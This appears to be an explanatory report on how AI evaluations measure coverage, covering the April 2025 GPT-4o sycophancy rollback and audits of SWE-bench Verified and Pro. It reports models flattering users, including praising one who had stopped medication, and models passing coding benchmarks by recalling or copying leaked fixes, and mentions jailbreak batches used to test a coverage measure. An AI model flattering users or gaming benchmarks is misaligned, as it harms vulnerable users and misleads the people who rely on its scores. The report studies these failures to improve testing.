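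The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. On average, successful jailbreaks raised RACC more than ordinary harmful prompts did, but on Vicuna, one of the three models, those from SorryBench raised it by 7.63%, compared with 7.62% for ordinary harmful prompts. When Wei and colleagues varied RACC's settings on Vicuna and SorryBench, jailbreaks never raised any of the three measures based on single directions by more than ordinary harmful prompts did, although Wei and colleagues claim the opposite in the accompanying text. There is also some doubt about what the directions represent, because the ORBench prompt that most raised the measure based on pairs was an ordinary question about protecting user data from hackers.

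RACC rises with the range of harms in a test set. Among sets of 100 prompts, those that covered ten categories of harm scored 52% higher than those that covered two, while the neuron criteria barely changed. But the 100 prompts used to find the directions determine which harms count. When Wei and colleagues tested the model on categories missing from those prompts, RACC fell by 25%. Someone therefore still has to choose the denominator, but by selecting a sample of harmful prompts instead of writing a list of scenarios.

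The method also requires access to a model's hidden states, so an outside tester couldn't use it on a commercial model available only through an online service. Wei and colleagues tested it on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Prompt coverage: matching tests to written requirements

Developers increasingly describe a program in ordinary language and leave a model to write the code. Test coverage can then also be measured against the description. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) measures the share of the requirements in a prompt that have at least one matching test.

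In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary. If n is greater than m, the function should return −1. A faulty version leaves out this last rule. Two ordinary tests each run every line of the faulty version. A third test, with n greater than m, exposes the fault but is redundant by statement coverage because it runs no new lines. Full prompt coverage requires it, because no other test matches the rule about returning −1.

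To match tests to requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues use a language model:

1. A program splits the prompt into separate requirements, leaving out material such as examples.
2. The language model judges whether a test follows from the whole prompt. Its "surprise" is −log P, where P is the probability it gives to "yes".
3. The procedure repeats the question while increasing the model's attention to one requirement. (Attention weights control how much each part of the text influences the rest of the computation.)
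4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, the requirement counts as covered by that test.

Suppose P rises from 0.60 to 0.75 when the model attends more to the rule about −1. The surprise then falls from 0.51 to 0.29, which suggests that the test relates to that rule. The prompt coverage score is the number of covered requirements divided by the total.

Tambon and colleagues checked the measure on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Test sets with higher prompt coverage caught more faults, even after allowing for the number of tests. With three tests per problem on HumanEval+, going from no to full coverage raised the chance of catching a fault by 39 percentage points when one model did the matching and by 15 points with another. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points. The effect shrank as the test sets grew.

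They then collected programs with faults that an initial set of tests had missed, and had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests. They gave the model either the faulty program with its untested lines marked or the prompt with its untested requirements marked. On HumanEval+, the new tests found 16 of 88 faults (18.2%) with marked lines and 43 (48.9%) with marked requirements. On LiveCodeBench, they found 16 of 68 (23.5%) with marked lines and 39 (57.4%) with marked requirements.

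Prompt coverage may not explain all of this difference. On HumanEval+, the tests written from the faulty code triggered 54 of the 88 faults but detected only 16. The model often found an input that made the program misbehave but failed to supply the correct expected output, perhaps because it was working from the faulty code. The study did not include a third condition in which the model saw the prompt without any marks, which would have shown how much the coverage information itself contributed.

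Prompt coverage also can't count requirements that nobody wrote down, including rules that seem too obvious to write down, such as not revealing one customer's address to another. If the kettle company's instructions never mention lost parcels, a suite can match every sentence in them and still contain no customer whose parcel went missing. The measure is most useful where the written specification is thorough. Tambon and colleagues tested it only on short Python tasks.

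### Testing a coverage measure with planted faults

A coverage measure is worth using if test sets that score higher on it find more faults. One way to check is to plant faults deliberately, which software engineers call mutation testing. For example, changing "days <= 14" to "days < 14" in the refund program would deny refunds to customers on the last permitted day. The tests with returns after 10 and 20 days would still pass, despite 100% statement and branch coverage. Only a test with a return on day 14 would catch the change. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* describes DeepMutation, which adapts the method to neural networks and can plant faults by altering a trained model directly.

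The kettle company could do something similar with its assistant. It might make 20 faulty versions, such as one with a 30-day refund window and another without the identity check. It would then draw many sets of 50 items from its suite and see whether those with higher coverage caught more of the faults. All the sets should be the same size, because adding items tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults found, even if higher coverage doesn't itself help find faults.

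Wei and colleagues ran a comparable check with real failures. They took a pool of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which had failed, and used coverage to decide which batches to select first. By the halfway point, selecting by RACC's combined score had found about 110 successful jailbreaks on average, against 89 for the neuron criteria. This is better evidence for RACC than its response to constructed test sets, because safety testers need to find such prompts.

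Planted faults, like HELM's list of omissions, include only what their makers think of, so the company should repeat the check with failures its customers have reported. If high-coverage sets would have caught no more of these failures than random sets of the same size, the company has no reason to use coverage to decide when to stop testing.

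## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a suite that missed flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's own tests missed this, but users noticed within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous, such as one praising a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

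OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which goes through the company's checks one by one.

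### What each check reported

The offline evaluations were fixed sets of test messages on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Their results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. An ordinary request, such as asking for an opinion on a café, was largely outside their scope. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the candidates for the April update reached the final round by scoring highest on intelligence and safety, so this version had presumably done well on both.

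Expert testers also chatted with the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was much clearer than OpenAI's post-mortem suggests.

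Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Users with the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

### A written rule with no test

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, prohibited sycophancy, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process.

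Measuring prompt coverage would have identified sycophancy as a requirement without a matching test. This gap is easier to find than the kettle company's missing parcels, because somebody had already written the requirement down. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report an evaluation for each behaviour in their specification, or explain why they have none. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose that it had no test for sycophancy and explain why.

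A test for sycophancy was also feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had one, but he also asks what it would have shown. That depends partly on the pass mark. A common rule is that a new version must be no worse than the current one. But the March version, which OpenAI restored when it rolled back the update, was also sycophantic, according to chief executive Sam Altman. Under that rule, a test might have stopped the April update while still allowing the March level of flattery.

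OpenAI has since built a suite that covers every policy section of its Model Spec that concerns text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses. A judge model grades each reply using a short rubric. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, though Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the suite doesn't weight prompts by importance or frequency of use.

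The suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause. If a model flattered users in 10% of relevant conversations, three prompts would miss it 73% of the time (0.9 cubed). Guo and Wolfe accept that the suite gives a low-resolution view and rely on other evaluations for detail. The suite would show that a rule has a test, but a rule as important as the one against flattery needs many more prompts. Outsiders can write these too. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

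### When users' approval trains the model and grades it

A sycophancy test would have filled the gap in coverage, but OpenAI also had a problem with how it graded answers during training. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

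The A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then took their approval as evidence that the model was good. Because the two results shared a bias, neither independently confirmed the other.

The kettle company could make the same mistake. Suppose its customers give a thumbs-up whenever they get a refund, including refunds the policy forbids. If the company trains its assistant on those ratings, the assistant will grant more forbidden refunds. An A/B test will then show that customers prefer the new version, and a larger test won't correct the mistake.

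User ratings are still useful. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, and a company that ignored ratings would miss many faults. But ratings mislead when an answer pleases someone now and serves them badly later, as when a chatbot encourages a person to stop taking their medication. To catch such cases, testers need a grader whose judgment doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as a clinician who reads the conversation.

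The evidence that ratings caused the flattery is not conclusive. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. But the approval process was weak whatever the cause, because testing whether people liked the model was a poor way to detect flattery.

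### Letting testers' unease stop a launch

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is an imperfect measurement or testers' impressions. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase for some updates, improve its offline and A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

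Testers' impressions may not deserve this much weight. New versions may often feel off to testers but turn out fine, and people remember the warning that proved right. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers raised similar concerns about harmless updates. Its promise also doesn't specify how many testers must object or who decides.

Even an unreliable warning can justify a pause, though, because delaying an optional update for a few days does little harm, while releasing this bad one exposed hundreds of millions of people to it. Testers could also make their unease measurable by marking the replies that bothered them, working out what those replies have in common, and writing test items for it. In April, a few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would probably have been enough to show the problem.

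### Sycophancy in later system cards

By August, OpenAI was measuring flattery directly instead of asking whether people enjoyed it. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of real replies and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

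OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but if a similar grader produced the test results, any kind of flattery that both graders miss could survive training and then pass the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepts that GPT-5 was a large improvement in the short term but worries that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests on sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance.

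### Drawing test items from real use

A more general way to find gaps in coverage is to compare a suite with records of what people actually do. The kettle company could take a random sample of recent chats, sort them into groups, compare each group's share of the traffic with its share of the suite, and add items where the suite falls short. Suppose it finds three groups:

| Group | Share of traffic | Items in suite | Items passed | Pass rate |
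|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 40% | 160 | 140 | 87.5% |
| Lost parcels | 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Is my damaged kettle safe? | 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The suite's score is 160 out of 200, or 80%. To estimate performance on real traffic, the company should multiply each pass rate by the group's share of traffic:

0.4 × 87.5% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 67%

The suite overstated the assistant's performance by 13 points because it consisted mostly of refunds, the assistant's best subject.

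To match the traffic, a 200-item suite would need 80 refund items, 100 parcel items and 20 safety items. But with only 20 safety items, the margin of error on that category is about 18 points, and flattery could hurt someone there, since the customer hopes to hear that the cracked kettle is fine. The company could instead use 60 refund, 80 parcel and 60 safety items, and still weight each category by its share of traffic when computing the overall score. The margin for safety questions would fall to about 10 points, while the margin for the overall score would rise only from 5.9 to 6.4.

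Anthropic took a similar approach to flattery in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked its model Claude for guidance into nine domains and measured sycophancy in each. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers also built a stress test from real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and Anthropic used the research in training its newer models.

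Sampling test items at random from real traffic would have made these problems hard to see. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, around 6% of the conversations Anthropic reviewed were requests for guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships. A random suite of 200 items would contain about 12 requests for guidance, including one or two about relationships.

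Evaluators can take questions from real conversations, but they still need a separate way to grade the answers. OpenAI's A/B test in April used real people's own questions, so it represented ordinary use better than a handwritten suite could. It still missed the flattery because OpenAI judged the answers by whether those people approved of them.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

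OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on real conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated process looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and judge models count the known kinds. After release, the team repeats the count on real traffic to see how accurately the first count predicted it.

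OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Among the types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, simulated deployment correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older suite of difficult prompts was right in seven. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same, largely because many rates hardly changed.

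It is uncertain whether this method would have caught the April update. None of the 20 tracked categories is called sycophancy. One of the closest is emotional reliance, where the model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly below its predecessor's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't follow a long conversation between a user and a flattering model, although the team's early experiments with several replies brought no meaningful improvement. If OpenAI had added a good sycophancy grader, the replay could still have produced thousands of examples before the release.

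### What past traffic leaves out

Privacy limits which conversations a company can use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use temporary chats for the subjects where flattery does the most harm. Outside testers usually have no access to private conversations. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

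Random samples can also miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. A tiny rate can still mean many people are affected. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A random sample of 200 users would probably include none of them. Testers who know about such a group can collect or write more items for it, as the kettle company did with safety questions, but random sampling is a poor way to discover that the group exists.

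Some uses also appear only after a product has changed or become popular. OpenAI says that people had begun relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. It argues that evaluations can't catch everything and that real use helps it find the subtler problems. That is true of uses nobody has seen yet, and it is a good reason to release updates gradually and watch them closely. The argument is a weaker defence of the April release, because OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in its own rules and a competitor had been testing for it since 2022. The day before the rollback, Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

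## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: unit tests as the standard of correctness

Users' approval proved a poor way to grade ChatGPT's answers. Computer code looks easier to grade, because an evaluator can run it and see whether it works. The usual method is the unit test, a short program that gives a piece of code a chosen input and checks the output.

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, uses unit tests to grade AI agents that repair real software. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and for the next year and a half AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned it and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. Many problems in both suites had tests that rejected correct solutions, and some had tests that accepted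 incorrect ones.

### From bug report to test item

Programmers store and discuss open-source code on the website GitHub. A user can report a fault in a project by opening an "issue". Someone who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new unit tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the official code. Jimenez and colleagues collected issues resolved this way in 12 Python projects.

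OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. A solution has to pass every test in both sets.

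A good item comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The issue reports that one of its functions crashed when a user entered (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test enters the same expression and checks the answer, so any sensible repair would pass.

Many items are less fair because programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. They already knew their function names and the wording of their error messages. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue is that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read.

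### Three reviewers for each problem

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously, as part of its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Unfair tests could therefore make a model look safer than it was. To remove them, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 problems. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

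Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems. Developers flagged 61.1% of problems for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining problems, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could.

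GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Discarding hard problems would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty. Scores rose within the difficulty levels too, which suggests that the developers had mostly removed impossible problems.

The screening required every developer to rate whether the tests were too strict, but not whether they were too lenient. Developers who noticed that a wrong solution could pass had only a general comments box in which to report it.

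Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were still faulty. They found 85 problems that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) of the 40 they inspected to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, which is 6% of the suite. Applying the same rate to problems that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They tried to be strict, and rejected one problem because the issue mentioned negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes, which a careful programmer might have handled anyway.

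### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault that one of them reported.

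The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the problem had what OpenAI calls "narrow" tests, which required details of the solution that the issue never mentioned. Another 26 had "wide" tests, OpenAI's term for tests that checked for features the issue never requested. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One item, taken from the Python code checker Pylint, has tests that are too narrow. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of how code is organised, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted them shown, as in "a : String". The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load that function by name. An agent could produce correct diagrams without a function of that name, but the test file would then crash while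 loading and never check them.

The example of wide tests comes from SymPy. Its function nthroot_mod is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, zero is one of the answers, but the function left it out, for example when n = 5, p = 17 and a = 289 (17 × 17). The item describes only this fault, but the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three. Agents often restored the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

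OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate it found is weak evidence about the other problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark's tasks were flawed. The audit found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers didn't review 362 of the tasks.

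Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5–10%. The reviews differed in thoroughness. In one, an objection from any of six engineers led to a second check, which will find more faults (and perhaps more borderline ones) than a quick inspection. Epoch AI's current page on the suite, *SWE-bench Verified*, still cites the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

All 82 problems had passed review by three people in 2024. Those reviewers weren't necessarily experts on the projects, and a function name in a test file can look harmless until someone tries to solve the problem without knowing it. By 2026 OpenAI could also use o3's failures to decide where to look.

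If no fair solution could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model that scored much above 83.6% would probably have used information that wasn't in the issues.

### Models that had seen the answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. It was always likely with Verified, because the issues and fixes are public and AI companies train models on public code. Half the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain, and nearly half come from one well-known project, the web framework Django. OpenAI warned of this risk when it released the suite.

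OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, had tests that required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and guessed that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

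OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in the suite. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach between turns, while a judge model rated how much each reply revealed. All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini reproduced most of one issue and the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only the problem's identification number. Claude quoted, word for word, a code comment that the human fix had removed.

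GPT-5 could see the solutions during these conversations, so it could have supplied hints. OpenAI had another judge model check for this, and its staff read through the conversations it published. But we can't tell from a few striking examples how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't give the size of the effect. A study of two older collections of short programming problems gives some indication. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), found that models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data, with a gap of 32% to 62.5%.

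Narrow tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. An agent can pass a fair item by programming well, even if it has never seen the fix, but its best chance of passing the Pylint item is to remember the name get_annotation. Contamination also makes unfair tests harder to find. When OpenAI looked for them, it left out the problems that o3 solved consistently, but o3 may have solved some of those only because it remembered details that the tests unfairly required.

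An agent can also look up the answer, because a copy of a project often includes its later history, which contains the human fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the issue and cuts off the agent's access to the internet.

### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

SWE-bench Pro was meant to avoid these faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public items come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Scale Labs hoped this would deter AI companies from training on the code. Human experts rewrote each problem and added a list of requirements, including function names where necessary, which would have fixed the Pylint item. People also checked that the tests were relevant and didn't fail at random.

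The best score on the 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported what the company found when it examined them. An automated filter first read each item's instructions and tests along with several models' attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. These then went through two reviews:

- AI agents examined each item several times, with the project's code to hand and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the suite.
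- Five experienced software engineers examined each item and formed their own view before they saw any of the automated analysis. They judged 249 items broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

The reviews differed more on what was wrong with the items. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, or about 69 items, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%, or about 30. Because lenient tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, OpenAI has good evidence that the suite is unreliable but much weaker evidence of whether a given model's score is too high or too low.

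Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter hadn't flagged. If 5% of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to 271, or 37% of the suite. If the engineers had checked a random sample of 60 unflagged items and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would have put the rate of broken items among the unflagged ones below about 5%. The filter may also have been better at finding strict tests than lenient ones, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a bad solution that passes a lenient test leaves no such record.

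The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI attributes the flaws in both suites to how they were made. Programmers write issues, fixes and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and the three often don't match closely enough to form a self-contained problem. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing AI. This should reduce contamination and mismatches between instructions and tests, but experts also make mistakes when they write problems from scratch, as they did in the mathematics suite FrontierMath.

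Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an "audit trail": the results of any reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner items. In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every problem they screened. Ganhotra complains that in 2026 OpenAI published its conclusions about both suites but not its verdict on each item. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't check the disputed cases or recalculate old scores using only the sound items.

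### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Researchers in automatic program repair have worried about lenient tests for more than a decade. They call a patch (a set of changes to code) "plausible" if it passes the available tests, and "correct" only if it does everything it should. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early audit by other researchers, who reran old patches and found some that had passed every test while damaging the program. In one set-up, the program being repaired was the interpreter for the language PHP, and the patched interpreter helped to run its own tests.

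*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. Django's escape() function converts certain characters so that a browser displays them safely, and its urlize() function turns web addresses in a text into links. A proper solution to the item has to change both escape() and the code that handles links. The tests check only escape(), so a patch that fixes escape() but not the link code passes.

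The obvious remedy is to add tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that first writes tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes more tests to catch them. This resembles planting faults to check a coverage measure, but the system uses the faults to improve the suite.

New tests can also unfairly reject correct solutions. If a system gets the expected results by running the developer's fix, the tests may include that developer's arbitrary choices. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developer's code, and some changed a different part of the program. *SWE-ABS* tries to keep its tests independent of such choices, but anyone who makes tests stricter should check them against several correct solutions as well as several wrong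 ones.

### Asking the maintainers

Tests can also miss qualities that matter to the people who have to look after the code. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush that compared SWE-bench Verified's grades with the decisions of real maintainers. (The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the four researchers.)

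Four maintainers from three of the suite's projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and why. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though all of them were already part of the official code. They were evidently stricter than the original reviewers, or inconsistent. Not every rejection of an AI patch can therefore be blamed on the model, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68.

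Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of problems and the maintainers would merge its patches on 34%, a raw gap of 36 points. The correction raises the merge rate to 34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test score stays at 70% because every human patch passes the tests, so the gap shrinks to 20 points. Across the five models, the raw gap averaged 34.9 points and the corrected gap 24.2. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

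With only 47 human patches, the 68% acceptance rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. In the example, a true acceptance rate of 55% would give a corrected merge rate of 62%, and a true rate of 81% would give 42%, so the gap could be from 8 to 28 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where one person made all the decisions.

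Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first group are false passes in the sense of *Probe to Generate*. Style matters to a maintainer who will have to read the code for years, but it may not matter to someone who wants a quick repair. When METR also counted patches as successes if the maintainer thought they were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores still fell by roughly half.

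METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this evidence weak, and the difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

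### One in 27

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit a month earlier gave reason to doubt this, since it found dozens of problems whose tests reject good solutions. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have merged a failed patch for only one of the issues (3.7%).

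The sample of 27 issues is too small to support firm conclusions. If the issues had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval around 1 in 27 would run from about 0.1% to 19%. That range includes 16.4%, the share of the whole suite that OpenAI found faulty, but its upper end is far below 59.4%. The issues also weren't drawn at random, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check.

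The two teams also counted different things. OpenAI checked whether an item's tests could reject a valid solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. A flawed test doesn't change the result when the patch is wrong anyway, and some of METR's models were weak enough to fail many fair problems. OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model struggled to solve, where unfair tests cause a larger share of the failures. METR also had a stricter standard for a valid patch. If the tests rejected a working patch and the maintainer disliked its style, METR counted the rejection as correct.

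Both findings can therefore be true. Unfair tests may have only slightly lowered the scores of the models in METR's study and still explain most of a stronger model's failures. This would also fit the slowdown near 80%. A researcher could check by taking a random sample of one current model's failures and asking maintainers whether each patch works and, separately, whether they would merge it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

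*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a three-part checklist for suites of this kind. The checklist is based on a study of 17 suites that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, and of published complaints about them.

Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Under the checklist, makers should keep agents away from the answers, clear leftover data between tasks, show that each task has a solution, and investigate surprising results in early trials. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it has succeeded. People should verify any unit tests, and makers should measure the tests' quality, for instance by code coverage. A suite that uses a judge model needs evidence that the judge agrees with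 people. Under the last part of the checklist, on reporting, makers should publish their data and graders, give the statistical uncertainty of their results, and estimate the effect of any flaws they couldn't remove.

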